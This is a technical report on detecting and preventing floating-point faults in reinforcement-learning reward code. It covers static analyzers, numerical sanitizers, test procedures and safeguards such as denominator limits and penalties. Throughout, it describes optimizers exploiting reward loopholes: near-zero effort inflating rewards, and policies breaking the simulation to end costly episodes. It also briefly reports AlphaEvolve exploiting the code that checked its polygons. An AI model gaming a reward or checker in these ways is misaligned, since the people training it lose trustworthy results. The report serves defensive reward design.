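
Many Python libraries do their heavy computation in C. In *A Multilanguage Static Analysis of Python Programs with Native C Extensions*, Monat, Ouadjaout and Miné extended Mopsa to follow a program from Python into C and back. They tested it on six libraries, the largest with about 5,800 lines, and analyzing each took less than five minutes. They left out applications that depend on large libraries such as NumPy, which excludes most reward code.

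The library most like a reward function was noise, which computes smooth random patterns with floating-point arithmetic. It has about 700 lines of C and 700 lines of Python, mostly tests. In 19 seconds, Mopsa proved that 99.6 percent of the C operations it checked, and all of the Python ones, were free of run-time errors. The tests also contained 21 assertions that an output lies between −1 and 1. An upper limit on the output is the most useful thing to prove for a reward designer, but Mopsa proved none of these assertions. Monat and colleagues explain that the outputs come from complex, repeated non-linear arithmetic, and that proving such properties was not their main goal.

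Mopsa can track relations between variables, but this was too slow for real programs, so it used plain intervals by default. Intervals greatly overestimate the range of a speed computed from two positions.

Mopsa reports uncaught exceptions in Python code, but floating-point operations can produce infinity without raising one. Plain Python raises an exception for division by zero, yet silently returns infinity when the float 10²⁰⁰ is multiplied by itself. NumPy normally raises no exception in either case. Proving that a reward function raises no exceptions therefore doesn't rule out an infinite reward.

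Mopsa's coverage of Python was also incomplete. *An Executable Structural Operational Formal Semantics for Python* (2021) ran it on 536 small test programs. Mopsa passed 138, failed 106 and could not complete 292, though the paper calls this kind of comparison "not ideal". The change log in OCaml's *package mopsa* lists only small Python fixes for version 1.2 (July 2025), and no support for NumPy or tensors.

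### Intervals on a tensor program

PyTorch and JAX can both represent the operations that a function performs as a computation graph. Each node of the graph is one operation, such as a square or a sum. An analyzer can start with an interval for each input and work through the graph, computing an interval for every node, without having to analyze the Python code itself.

Such tools exist for neural networks, and they are fast. *Fast and Scalable Abstract Interpretation for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) turns an abstract interpreter into ordinary tensor code, which PyTorch's compiler can optimize. A reward function has far fewer operations than a network, so speed shouldn't be an obstacle.

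Rounding needs more care, because PyTorch always rounds to nearest instead of rounding the bounds outward. A custom evaluator can compensate by moving each bound outward to the next floating-point number after every basic operation. Exponentials and sines need a wider margin, because their errors can exceed half an ulp.

Tensor code can also hide a guard from the analyzer. To avoid dividing by zero, programmers often write

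r = where(E > 0, v / E, 0)

This computes v / E for every robot and then discards the results where E is zero. In the graph, the division comes before the selection, so the analyzer raises an alarm even though the bad value never reaches the reward. If the designer writes v / maximum(E, 0.01) instead, the divisor's interval starts at 0.01 and the alarm disappears.

### DEBAR

*Detecting Numerical Bugs in Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Ren and colleagues, 2020) presented DEBAR. It analyzes the computation graph of a neural network written in TensorFlow, another machine-learning library, before the network is trained.

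A tensor can hold millions of numbers, and when Zhang and colleagues stored an interval for each one, the analysis took more than 30 minutes on 33 of their 57 networks. Storing one interval for a whole tensor is fast but imprecise, so DEBAR starts with one and splits it only where the program treats parts of the tensor differently. It also records linear relations between these parts.

An example in the DEBAR paper computes a rectangle's edges as centre − offset and centre + offset, then divides 1 by the area. If the centre lies between −1 and 1 and the offset between 1 and 2, the width is at least 2, but plain interval analysis allows a width of zero and falsely warns of division by zero. DEBAR tracks how both edges relate to the centre, so the centre cancels when one edge is subtracted from the other, much as a robot's old position cancels in Fluctuat's affine forms.

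DEBAR found all the known bugs in nine small networks and raised no false alarms. On 48 larger networks from TensorFlow's research collection, it raised 529 alarms. Zhang and colleagues confirmed 299 as real, most of them by constructing inputs that triggered the error, and classed the other 230 as false. Without the linear relations, DEBAR would have raised 641 false alarms. The analysis took 12 seconds per network on average.

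The false alarms were very uneven. Three networks produced 48 each, while 32 of the 48 produced none. These were the causes:

| Cause of the false alarm | Number |
|---|---|
| The program selects tensor elements by an index unknown in advance | 116 |
| A loop | 50 |
| Both an unknown index and non-linear arithmetic | 48 |
| Non-linear arithmetic | 15 |
| Missing information about a tensor's shape | 1 |

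A typical reward function has some non-linear arithmetic, such as squared torques, but few loops or unknown indices. It should therefore cause fewer false alarms than these networks did, although nobody has tested this.

DEBAR checks only eight functions, including division, logarithm, exponential and square root. It flags a division only if the divisor can be zero, so it would miss a divisor of 10⁻³⁰ and the enormous finite reward it produces.

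### RANUM and its successors

RANUM extends DEBAR to PyTorch programs whose graph can change while they run. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Reliability Assurance for Deep Neural Network Architectures Against Numerical Defects*, tested both tools on 63 programs with 79 known defects. RANUM found all 79 and DEBAR found 48, and both took less than three seconds per defect. The comparison doesn't count false alarms. The programs come from the GRIST benchmark, which has no corrected versions, as *Real Faults in Deep Learning Fault Benchmarks* (2024) points out. GRIST therefore can't be used to test whether a tool stops reporting a defect once it is fixed.

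For each alarm, RANUM tries to build a training example and an input that together cause the failure. It succeeded in 93 percent of runs. The unsuccessful runs involved six defects, two of which were divisions that go wrong only when the divisor is extremely close to zero. The efficiency reward v / E goes wrong in the same way.

Li and colleagues compared RANUM's repairs with those of the programs' developers and decided that 13 defects needed no repair. In some of these, the divisor started at a random value and was very unlikely to come close enough to zero to cause an error. Leaving such a division unrepaired is reasonable when a smaller divisor doesn't improve the network's objective, but it would be a mistake for v / E, because the optimizer raises the reward by pushing E towards zero.

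RANUM's suggested repairs limit the range of a value, for example by keeping the input of a logarithm at 10⁻³⁸ or more. RANUM checks only for NaN and infinity, so the same limit on E would count as a repair even though it would still allow a reward of 10³⁸.

Neither DEBAR nor RANUM measures how far rounding moves a result from its exact value, so both would miss a computed speed that is twice the true one. *Type-Based Approaches to Rounding Error Analysis* (2025) notes that many tools based on abstract interpretation have this limit, and that abstract interpretation can greatly overestimate rounding errors when it does bound them.

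Later tools also look for wrong finite results, but they rely on testing, not proof. Sharmin, Zahid and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Detecting Numerical Instability in Machine Learning Applications via Soft Assertions*, found all 79 GRIST defects and 13 more in 15 other programs. One example is PyTorch's cosine similarity, which measures how closely two vectors point the same way. To avoid dividing by zero, PyTorch treats any vector shorter than 10⁻⁸ as having length 10⁻⁸, so for a vector of length 9.2 × 10⁻⁹, the function returned 0.84 instead of 0.91. Both values are finite and within the valid range, so an analyzer that only checks ranges would miss the error. *An Investigation on Numerical Bugs in GPU Programs Towards Automated Bug Detection* (2026) presents a similar testing tool for GPU code.

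### The input-range problem

All these proofs start from ranges for the inputs. DEBAR lets users declare these ranges and otherwise assumes that an input can be any finite number. When Zhang and colleagues removed all the declared ranges, accuracy fell by 6.2 percentage points. DEBAR had checked about 3,300 operations, so the drop amounts to roughly 200 false alarms on top of the original 230, though the researchers call the effect relatively small.

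RANUM goes further and counts something as a defect only if inputs and weights within their valid ranges can trigger it. The valid input range is obvious for an image classifier, because earlier code scales every pixel to between 0 and 1. But a reward function gets its inputs from a physics simulator, which guarantees no such range. In MuJoCo, a robot can move 1,000 kilometres in one step and still pass the simulator's checks.

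The designer can solve this by checking the simulator's output before computing the reward. For the reward r = v / (E + 0.001) with one motor, the code could accept a step only if all of these tests are true:

|x_old| ≤ 10,000
|x_new| ≤ 10,000
|d| ≤ 0.1, where d = x_new − x_old
|torque| ≤ 1

If any test fails, as it does for a NaN, the code ends the episode with a fixed low reward. The code must run the tests in this order, so that the subtraction can't overflow, and then compute the speed from d.

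| How the analyzer gets the ranges | What it can prove | Reward if the robot jumps 1,000 km |
|---|---|---|
| It assumes any finite number | Nothing useful, because the subtraction and the square can overflow | 10¹¹ |
| The designer declares them | r is at most about 10,000 if the declaration is true | 10¹¹ |
| The code checks them | r is at most about 10,000 for every input | The fixed low reward |

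With the check in place, the proof no longer depends on the simulator. The code to analyze is a few lines long, and plain intervals are enough because the code tests d directly, so the analyzer doesn't need to relate the two positions. The check adds a few comparisons per step, which a GPU can do for thousands of robots at once.

The check can't detect a false movement that stays within the limits. In the contact example, a long time step threw a foot upward at 9 metres per second. If the same fault occurred in the forward direction, the robot would move 0.09 metres in a step and pass the check.

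### Is proof cheap, or is the fault out of reach?

Reward functions may be short enough for analyzers to quickly rule out errors such as division by zero, but useful limits on a result can be much harder to prove. In analyses that mostly concerned such errors, Fluctuat took 10 milliseconds for an arctangent routine, Mopsa took 19 seconds for the noise library, and DEBAR took under two minutes for a network with 208,412 operations. Proving useful limits was harder for the noise library and for the sine routine that Airbus engineers analyzed with Fluctuat.

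The documented cases partly support the objection that the fault usually lies in the simulator or in a learned component, where a proof about the reward formula is irrelevant. Sims's swimmers and Cheney's soft robots exploited the simulator's time steps, and Feldt's brake programs exploited an overflow in the simulator. But in the carbon-atom case the flaw was in the energy formula used as the score, and AlphaEvolve exploited the code that checked its polygons.

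An analyzer would have helped in only some of these cases. If the carbon energy formula divided by a power of the distance, an analyzer would have raised an alarm, because nothing prevented two atoms from occupying the same point. The physicists might still have dismissed the alarm, since real atoms never do. An analyzer would have found nothing to report in the polygon checker, which had no run-time error. Feldt's simulator was originally written in C, and Astrée checks C programs for overflow, so it may be possible to prove that a small simulator is free of overflow.

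A general physics engine is much harder to analyze. MuJoCo's core is written in C, so analyzers could in principle read it. But it computes contact forces through repeated calculations on lists whose length changes from step to step, and loops and unknown indices contributed to 214 of DEBAR's 230 false alarms. Astrée's developers needed years to tune their tool to one family of Airbus programs. Even a proof that MuJoCo never overflows would not rule out false energy like that of Sims's swimmers or Cheney's robots, which consisted of ordinary finite numbers. Proof is therefore worth trying on the reward function, together with a check on its inputs, but rarely on the simulator.

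Learned reward models fall between these cases. DEBAR analyzed a language model with a billion parameters in four seconds, so it is feasible to search a large network for operations that could return NaN. It is harder to establish useful bounds on the network's output. If a layer adds up 1,000 inputs between −1 and 1, with weights in the same range, the interval for each sum is −1,000 to 1,000. Without steps that rescale the values, the interval grows a thousandfold with every such layer and passes the float32 limit after 13 layers, even if the real outputs stay near 1. It is simpler for the designer to check the range of the model's score before using it, as with the simulator's output.

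## What do numerical sanitizers and run-time checks catch?

Run-time checks look for numerical faults while a program runs, so they also work on a simulator that is too complex for a sound analyzer. The checks that need the least computation detect NaN, infinity and the operations that produce them. Numerical sanitizers add extra calculations to a program and can also detect finite values that rounding has made wrong. Neither will report an enormous reward that the computer calculated correctly. Both also cover only the states that the program reaches, unlike a proof, which covers every input.

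### Flags and traps on the processor

A CPU raises status flags by default, but a program can also request a trap, which interrupts it at the faulty operation. On Linux, the program then receives a SIGFPE signal, as the Exascale Computing Project's *Tools and Techniques for Floating Point Analysis* (2017) explains. With traps for invalid operations, division by zero and overflow, computing the efficiency reward r = v / E stops the program the first time the robot's motors are off and E is zero. A trap for inexact results would be useless, because almost every operation would trigger it.

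Floating-point status flags record an error without stopping the program. Johnny's Software Lab's *Floating-Point Error Handling in C++* calls them "sticky" because they stay set until cleared, so a designer can clear them before computing a reward and read them afterwards. This reveals faults that later code has hidden. If 0/0 gives NaN and a hand-written limit turns the NaN into 10, the finished reward looks normal, but the invalid-operation flag is still set. The flag doesn't show which line caused the error.

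Flags and traps miss a NaN that already exists, such as one from a data file or a graphics processor, because adding to a quiet NaN raises no new exception. They also miss large finite values. At a torque of 10⁻¹⁵ and a speed of 1 metre per second, the reward is 10³⁰ and the only exception raised is inexact.

### Checks in NumPy, PyTorch and JAX

The NumPy setting `seterr(all="raise")` turns floating-point warnings into errors that stop the program. Examples from Stable-Baselines3 show that it catches a division by zero and the overflow from computing 10¹⁰⁰⁰, but adding 1 to an existing NaN causes neither a warning nor an error. The setting also has no effect on PyTorch or on a simulator's compiled code.

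The "all" option includes underflow, which is often harmless. With a reward of exp(−100 d²) in float64, the reward would underflow when a robot is 3 metres from its target, and the error would stop the run, although a reward of zero is fine there. The designer can tell NumPy to ignore underflow and still catch the division by zero that would occur if E underflowed to zero.

PyTorch's anomaly detection raises an error when a gradient becomes NaN and shows the earlier operation whose gradient it was computing. Rewards from a simulator usually have no gradient, so the error appears only after a NaN reward has reached the training loss, and it points to the loss calculation instead of the reward code. The check does not detect infinity, so an infinite gradient, such as that of arccosine at 1, passes until a later multiplication by zero turns it into NaN.

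JAX has two tools for catching floating-point errors at run time. The `debug_nans` setting checks the output of each compiled function and, if it contains a NaN, reruns the function one operation at a time to locate the cause. It misses a NaN that arises and disappears inside the function, and detecting infinity requires a separate setting. `checkify` can add tests for NaN and for zero divisors inside the compiled code, but it returns an error value that has no effect unless the program reads it. These tests catch a NaN that later disappears, but not a product that overflows to infinity. They also flag `where(E > 0, v / E, 0)` when `E` is zero, even though the code discards the result of that division.

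Stable-Baselines3 provides VecCheckNan, a wrapper around the learning environment that checks every action, observation and reward for non-finite values and reports where the first one came from. The library's guide demonstrates it on an environment that returns NaN in 1 percent of steps and infinity in another 1 percent. A run planned for 200,000 steps should therefore stop after about 50.

VecCheckNan can't check values that stay inside the environment. If a joint force is NaN and the robot therefore receives no penalty, the wrapper doesn't detect the NaN unless the force is also part of the observation.

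### Tracing a NaN to its source

Detecting a NaN reward doesn't explain what caused it. Laguna (2023) points out that printing a bad value is not enough to find the cause, because NaN and infinity spread quickly and the printed variable may be far from where the error began.

*FlowFPX* (Allred, Li and colleagues, 2024) presents a tool for the programming language Julia that records where each NaN or infinity arises, which operations pass it on and where it disappears. The paper applies it to a shallow-water simulation that worked when a setting controlling the length of the time step was 0.9, but produced large areas of NaN at 1.6. In the log, one NaN came from subtracting minus infinity from minus infinity, and an infinity came from squaring −1.5 × 10³¹ in float32. That number was already absurd for a water simulation, so the calculation had gone wrong well before the first exception.

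The tool can also replace the result of an operation with NaN to test how the rest of the program handles it. In a library that solves differential equations, an injected NaN caused the program to report that it was stopping and then loop forever, because a comparison with NaN kept returning false.

A designer can easily apply this test to reward code without any special tool, by replacing one simulator output at a time with NaN and checking the reward. If a robot whose height is NaN still receives its bonus for staying upright, the code has a loophole. But a clean result can mislead. Allred and colleagues found no faults in a package that simulates moving bodies, only because their tool had injected no NaNs. The package left all its arithmetic to another library, which they had excluded from the test.

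### How NSan finds a wrong finite number

A speed that is twice its true value raises no useful exception, so detecting the error requires a more accurate value for comparison. Shadow execution provides one by repeating every calculation in higher precision. *NSan* (Courbet, 2021) describes a Google Research tool that does this for programs in languages such as C and C++. The tool is now part of the compiler framework LLVM (*NumericalStabilitySanitizer.cpp*), and the option `-fsanitize=numerical` turns it on in Clang, LLVM's C and C++ compiler.

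The compiler inserts the extra calculations when it translates the program. Each float32 number gets a float64 copy, called its shadow, and each float64 number gets a 128-bit shadow. Whenever the program adds two numbers, the inserted code also adds their shadows. It also keeps each number's shadow when the program passes the number between functions or stores it in memory.

NSan compares a number with its higher-precision shadow copy when a function passes the number to another function, returns it or stores it in memory. If the two differ by more than a tolerance, by default 1 part in 100,000, NSan prints both values and the location in the code. It also warns when a comparison such as `r > best` would give a different result with the shadow values.

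For the robot 10,000 metres from the origin, which moves at 0.5 metres per second in steps of 0.001 seconds, NSan would compare these values:

| Quantity | Program (float32) | Shadow (float64) | Relative difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| x_old | 10,000 | 10,000 | 0 |
| x_new | 10,000.00098 | 10,000.0005 | 0.00000005 |
| x_new − x_old | 0.00098 | 0.0005 | 0.95 |
| v | 0.98 | 0.5 | 0.95 |

The new position's rounding error is well within the tolerance, but the subtraction magnifies it, so NSan warns as soon as the program returns or stores the speed.

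NSan gives this warning only if the simulator was also compiled with it. If only the reward function was compiled with NSan, x_new arrives as 10,000.00098 without a shadow value, and NSan creates one by copying that number. The shadow value then contains the same rounding error, so the original and shadow calculations both give a speed of 0.98, and NSan gives no warning.

NSan and exception checks find different faults in the efficiency reward:

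| Fault | Exception check | NSan |
|---|---|---|
| Torque of 0, so the reward is infinite | Yes | No, the shadow is infinite too |
| Torque of 10⁻²⁵, so E underflows to zero in float32 | Yes | Yes, the shadow of E is 10⁻⁵⁰ |
| Speed of 0.98 instead of 0.5 | No | Yes, if NSan also covers the simulator |
| Torque of 10⁻¹⁵, so the reward is 10³⁰ | No | No, the shadow is also 10³⁰ |
| A simulated spring that gains energy | No | No, the shadow takes the same time steps |

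The last two rows include some of the most damaging faults, and higher precision doesn't help with either row. Logging the largest reward would catch the faults in the fourth row.

### What NSan costs and finds

In a small test that adds up float32 numbers, NSan made the program 2.3 times slower. With float64 numbers it was 17 times slower, because the checks then need 128-bit arithmetic, which most processors don't support in hardware. Courbet also ran NSan on seven programs from a standard benchmark suite, which took about 10 to 135 times as long with compiler optimizations on. NSan was still at least six times faster than FpDebug, an earlier tool. It also quadruples a program's memory use.

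It flagged 1,642 instructions in these seven programs, nearly all of them in two. Courbet examined a sample and found both real faults and false positives. One real fault, in a program that draws 3D scenes, has the same form as the efficiency reward. The code subtracts two positions and divides the difference by a small number, after checking only that the divisor is greater than a tiny constant.

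Some false positives are inaccurate values that do no harm. Subtracting two nearly equal numbers may leave almost no correct digits, but the error doesn't matter if the program only tests whether the difference is below 0.00001. Users can suppress such warnings for a function or a file. Before suppressing them in reward code, the designer should check whether anything later divides by the difference.

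### EFTSanitizer

A sanitizer that compares results with a higher-precision shadow computation can still miss errors. In float64, 1 + 1.7 × 10³⁰⁸ − 1.7 × 10³⁰⁸ gives 0 instead of 1. A 128-bit shadow computation also gives 0, so the sanitizer finds no discrepancy.

Chowdhary and Nagarakatte (2022), in *Fast Shadow Execution for Debugging Numerical Errors using Error Free Transformations*, take a different approach with their tool EFTSanitizer. It uses the fact that the rounding error of a single addition is itself a floating-point number, which a few more ordinary operations can recover. For the robot's position, with a = 10,000 and b = 0.0005 in float32, these are:

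x = a + b = 10,000.000977
b′ = x − a = 0.000977
a′ = x − b′ = 10,000
error = (a − a′) + (b − b′) = −0.000477

EFTSanitizer stores this error with the new position. After the program subtracts the old position, the result is 0.000977 with a known error of −0.000477, and adding the two gives the correct step of 0.0005. None of this needs 128-bit arithmetic, so the processor can do it all in hardware.

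EFTSanitizer found every fault in a set of 46 small test programs, with no false positives. It also found previously unreported NaNs or infinities in four established scientific programs. Chowdhary and Nagarakatte traced an infinity in one of these programs, Laghos, to a square root that returned zero and later led to a division by zero. Across ten programs, EFTSanitizer made execution 6.55 times slower on average, or 12.3 times when it also recorded how errors spread.

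The recorded history also helps with finite errors. In a program that solves four linear equations, the first answer was 62.62, with no correct digits. The history showed that the error came from a subtraction that had returned 4,832 and was wrong by about 75. Later steps amplified that error of less than 2 percent until it dominated the answer.

EFTSanitizer can start in the middle of a run, so a designer could let a simulation run at full speed and switch the tool on just before a suspicious reward. The tool can't recover rounding errors from before that point.

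### Tools for graphics processors

NVIDIA's graphics processors have no floating-point exception flags or traps, so software has to check the results. GPU-FPX adds a test after the floating-point instructions in the machine code, so it also works on closed-source libraries. Li and colleagues ran it on 151 programs with the data supplied for them and found exceptions that might matter in 26. Twelve of those programs produced a NaN, an infinity or a division by zero, and the other 14 produced only subnormal numbers.

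GPU-FPX slowed more than 60 percent of the programs by less than a factor of ten. Checking only a sample of the calls to each GPU routine reduces the slowdown. For one program that recommends films, checking one call in 256 cut the running time from 70 minutes to 5 without missing any exceptions. Checking one call in 64 missed some exceptions in three of the 12 programs that had serious ones. Sampling is a poor choice for reward code, because a single faulty step may be enough to produce a false extreme reward.

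Li and colleagues also tested the compiler option for fast, less exact arithmetic. In a simulation of heart muscle, the option replaced subnormal numbers with zero, and six new divisions by zero appeared. A designer should therefore test the reward with the same compiler options as the training run.

Li, Baranowski and colleagues (2025), in *Array Programming on GPUs*, extended GPU-FPX to Tensor Cores, the units that multiply matrices in machine learning. They describe a neural-network program that kept producing NaNs. The program took 24 seconds to run under GPU-FPX instead of 3, and the tool's report showed that the data entering the calculation already contained a NaN. The programmer had created an array and wrongly assumed that it contained zeros, when it held whatever was left in memory.

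They also ran the same matrix calculation on several processors. Every entry of the result was 0 on an ordinary CPU and on NVIDIA's V100 and A100, 191.875 on NVIDIA's H100, and 255.875 on AMD's MI100. They had chosen the inputs to expose differences in how the hardware adds numbers, so such gaps will be rare in practice. Still, a reward that passes its tests on one model of GPU could fail on another.

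AMD's processors support traps, and *FloatGuard* (Miao, Laguna and Rubio-González, 2023) uses them to find floating-point exceptions in whole programs. It reports exceptions in 507 of 565 programs, with a slowdown that grows at most in proportion to the number of exceptions.

Tools that detect floating-point exceptions catch only some of the numerical bugs in GPU programs. *An Investigation on Numerical Bugs in GPU Programs Towards Automated Bug Detection* examined 397 numerical bugs developers had reported and fixed. Only about 12 percent concerned special values such as NaN and infinity, while 45 percent showed up as wrong results. The study's tool, which generates unusual inputs and looks for several kinds of bug, reported 226 bugs across 186 mathematical functions. Developers had confirmed 60 of those bugs.

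### Why random testing misses the states that matter

All these tools check only the calculations that a run performs. Chowdhary and Nagarakatte say that their own kind of tool monitors a program "for a single input". This limit matters more in reinforcement learning, because training is meant to move the policy away from the states it visited at first.

Suppose a robot has eight motors and an untrained policy picks each torque at random between −1 and 1. The chance that all eight torques fall within 0.01 of zero on a given step is 0.01⁸, or 1 in 10¹⁶. A test of ten million random steps will practically never include such a step, but a trained policy can produce one every time by outputting zeros.

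The effect on the efficiency reward is large even at moderate torques:

| Torque on each of the eight motors | E | Reward at 1 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Random between −1 and 1 | about 2.7 | about 0.4 |
| 1 | 8 | 0.125 |
| 0.001 | 0.000008 | 125,000 |
| 0.000001 | 8 × 10⁻¹² | 1.25 × 10¹¹ |
| 0 | 0 | Infinity |

Random testing covers the first row very thoroughly and the last three not at all.

### A test procedure before training

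The designer can add the missing states by hand. Besides a random policy, the test should run extreme ones, such as motors off, tiny torques, full torques, and full torques that reverse at every step. A robot with its motors off soon stops, so some runs should start with the robot already moving. Other runs should start far from the origin, exactly on the target, or with two objects touching.

Calling the reward function directly, without the simulator, is also worthwhile. Three inputs with 20 test values each, including zero, the smallest positive number, very large numbers, infinity and NaN, give only 8,000 combinations. Many are physically impossible, but a broken simulation might still produce them.

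During these runs, the program should record the largest reward, the smallest absolute value of every denominator, and the states in which they occurred. Recording the denominators can expose errors that the rewards alone would miss. If the motors are nearly off while the robot stands still, E may be 10⁻¹² and the reward 0, but the reward would be enormous if the robot moved with E that small. Writing down the highest plausible reward beforehand also helps. If no legitimate gait could exceed 10 metres per second or use an E below 1, any reward above 10 needs an explanation.

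The next check is to run the same simulator step in float32 and float64, from the same state and with the same action, and compare the results. Recalculating only the reward in float64 isn't enough, because the stored float32 positions are already rounded. In the example at 10,000 metres, the speed would again come out as 0.98. MuJoCo uses float64 and MuJoCo Warp uses float32, so a designer can often run the same model in both. The comparison should cover only one or a few steps, because small differences grow quickly once a robot touches the ground.

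*The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* (2026) provides some evidence that such comparisons work. The researchers planted typical mistakes in nine GPU programs, all of which could still pass the usual test with one fixed input shape. Testing with varied random inputs against a float64 reference exposed all nine, and all 15 correct programs passed. The test stored the random seed, so every failure could be reproduced exactly. The researchers chose the mistakes themselves, so the perfect score is weak evidence that the method catches other kinds of faults.

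Comparing float32 and float64 runs will not reveal energy added by long time steps, because it appears in both. The designer can detect it by repeating some runs with a much shorter step. The simulated foot that hit the ground at 1 metre per second left it at 9 metres per second with a step of 0.01 seconds, but at about 1.005 with a step of 0.001 seconds.

The last part of the procedure is a short training run or evolutionary search on the real reward, which can find states that nobody thought of. The designer then inspects the highest-scoring trajectories. A spike is easy to see in a plot of reward per step. In a normal walk of 1,000 steps, each step contributes about a thousandth of the total, while a single false reward of 10⁸ would account for practically all of it. Exploits that gain a little reward on every step, like the twitching of Sims's swimmers, don't stand out in such a plot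 but are much easier to notice in a video.

### Keeping the checks on during training

A test before training covers only the policies that existed then. Suppose each update reduces the robot's torque by 1 percent. After 1,000 updates, the torque is about 0.00004 of its original value, and the efficiency reward at the same speed is more than 500 million times higher. No single update looks suspicious, but the final states have almost nothing in common with those in the test.

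Checks that take little compute can stay on throughout a run. Recording the largest reward, the smallest denominator and the number of non-finite values takes a few operations per robot per step, which is negligible next to the simulation. The code should record them before it limits or replaces any values, since a limit of 10 would make a reward of 10³⁰ look like an ordinary good score.

Sanitizers are too slow to run all the time, but the designer can use them to check the most suspicious episodes. If the program saves the starting state, random seed and actions of its ten highest-reward episodes every hour, the designer can replay them under NSan. Ten episodes of 1,000 steps take one second on a simulator that runs 10,000 steps per second, so at NSan's worst measured slowdown of 135 times, the replay takes just over two minutes. A replay on a CPU may not reproduce the rounding of a run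 on a GPU, so the program should also save intermediate states and restart the replay from them every few steps.

The case of the soft robot that flew away shows that fixed thresholds won't catch everything. Someone should therefore watch the highest-reward episodes regularly, even when no check has flagged a problem.

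## Which safeguards in the code work, and which create new loopholes?

Most quick fixes to a reward formula prevent division by zero but still reward the robot for bringing the denominator close to zero. Adding a small constant to the denominator or capping the reward can still let a robot with idle motors score far higher than one that walks. Removing the division is safer. Giving invalid results the worst possible score also works, provided the robot can't gain by ending the episode early.

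### A constant in the denominator

The usual fix for the efficiency reward r = v / E is to add a small constant c to the denominator, which gives v / (E + c). This prevents division by zero and limits the reward to the top speed divided by c, but it still creates the wrong incentive. With c = 0.001, a robot that glides at 1 metre per second with no torque earns 1,000 per step, while one that walks at the same speed with E = 10 earns about 0.1.

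Rounding errors can still produce rewards as large as those for walking. A robot 10 metres from the origin that creeps forward by one float32 ulp per step has a computed speed of 0.000095 metres per second. With its motors off, it earns 0.095 per step, almost as much as it would by walking. At 100 metres, moving one ulp per step earns it 0.76 per step.

A larger constant reduces the problem but also weakens the incentive to save effort:

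| Constant c | Gliding at 1 m/s | Walking at 1 m/s | Motor-off speed that earns as much as walking | Gain from halving the walker's E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 0.1 | 0.0001 m/s | 100% |
| 1 | 1 | 0.091 | 0.09 m/s | 83% |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.5 m/s | 33% |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.0091 | 0.91 m/s | 5% |

The quotient also has a flaw unrelated to rounding. If effort grows with the square of speed, so that E = 10v², then v / E equals 1 / (10v), and walking more slowly always scores higher. Adding the constant c to E makes the best speed √(c/10), which is 1 centimetre per second for c = 0.001 and 1 metre per second for c = 10. The constant is therefore a weight that needs tuning, and a value like 0.001 is a poor choice for this robot.

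Adding a constant to a denominator that can be negative only changes which value causes division by zero. For example, score / (baseline + 0.001) divides by zero when the baseline is −0.001.

### Clipping

Clipping limits the reward to a fixed range. With a cap of 10, the gliding robot earns 10 per step, which is still 100 times as much as the walker. The cap removes the incentive to raise the reward from 10 to 10⁸, but the robot still has an incentive to reach 10.

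Lowering the cap doesn't solve this. With a cap of 0.2, gliding still earns twice as much as walking. With a cap of 0.1, the two earn the same, but then the agent gets no extra reward for walking more efficiently. No cap can make gliding earn less than walking, because clipping can make two rewards equal but can't reverse their order.

Clipping also hides the fault from any log that records rewards only after the cap.

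The designer could instead treat any reward above 10 as invalid. An optimizer can then earn a reward just below that limit, for example 9.99 by gliding at 1 metre per second with E = 0.1001. Limiting the inputs works better because the designer can estimate the physically possible range of speeds and torques.

Setting a minimum for the denominator is also more effective than capping the result. If the code divides by max(E, 5), walking still earns 0.1, gliding earns 0.2, and creeping by one ulp at 10 metres earns 0.00002. To choose the minimum, the designer must know roughly how little effort a legitimate gait needs, and the robot gains nothing by reducing E below 5. An impossible speed of 10⁸ metres per second would still earn 20 million, so the speed needs its own check.

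### Replacing invalid rewards

When a reward is NaN or infinite, the code has to substitute some number, and the only safe choice is the worst possible score. The worst score depends on the task. In *Improve closure by returning more reasonable values*, a discussion among users of gplearn, a library that evolves formulas to fit data, one user replaces NaN with infinity. This is correct because the program minimizes an error. In code that maximizes a reward, the same replacement would give the invalid result the best possible score.

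Another user in the discussion suggests capping each error at 1,000 after the replacement. An invalid formula then ties with a valid one whose prediction is off by 2,000, so the search can't rank the valid formula higher.

Replacing an invalid result with a neutral-looking score can also rank it above valid results. *Improving Neural Symbolic Regression with a Diverse Prior and Post-training Alignment* (2026) compares programs that search for formulas, and gives every failed run an R² of 0, including runs whose formula evaluates to NaN. R² measures how well a formula fits, and is 1 for a perfect fit, 0 for always predicting the average, and negative for anything worse. A failed run therefore outranks a valid formula with a negative R². The paper calls the rule imperfect and uses it only to compare finished results, where it does little harm. If the rule were used as a training reward, a program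 would get a higher reward for failing than for producing a valid formula with a negative R².

The gplearn users also disagreed about how harsh the penalty should be. One argued that giving invalid formulas the worst score amounts to deleting them, and that a milder penalty would let their useful parts survive. Another replied that instability makes a model objectively much worse. A milder penalty is reasonable if someone will check the final formula, but it is risky in a reward because the optimizer may select invalid states whose other rewards outweigh the penalty.

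### When ending the episode pays

After a NaN, the simulated state is usually useless, so the code should end the episode. Whether ending it early lowers the robot's total reward depends on the rewards it would otherwise have received. The robot arm that loses a point for each centimetre between its hand and the target typically scores −30 per step, or −30,000 over 1,000 steps. If it causes a NaN on the tenth step and receives a penalty of −1,000 for that step, its total is only −1,270. Training will therefore favour policies that break the simulation.

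To prevent this, the penalty must be at least as bad as the worst possible total reward for the rest of the episode. If the hand can be up to 2 metres from the target, the worst reward per step is −200, so a failure near the start needs a penalty of about −200,000. If the training algorithm discounts future rewards by 1 percent per step, −20,000 is enough, because 200 / 0.01 = 20,000.

The problem also occurs without numerical faults. *Visualizing Movement Control Optimization Landscapes* (2019) plots how the score of a simulated movement changes with its parameters, and shows that ending the episode as early as possible can be a good strategy when rewards are negative. Many benchmarks counter this with a bonus for every step the robot stays upright, but the paper argues that earlier work had not emphasized the danger enough.

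A single penalty of −200,000 can itself outweigh all the other rewards in a training batch. Rescaling the reward so that it is never negative works better. For the arm, 1 − d/200, with d in centimetres, lies between 0 and 1, and a typical step earns 0.85. If the code gives an invalid step zero and ends the episode, an arm that fails on the tenth step collects 7.65 instead of the 850 it would earn for a full episode.

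Positive rewards can create the opposite incentive, to prolong the episode. If the episode also ends when the hand reaches the target, the arm collects more reward by hovering next to it. The designer can let the episode continue after success, or give the reward for all the remaining steps when the hand reaches the target.

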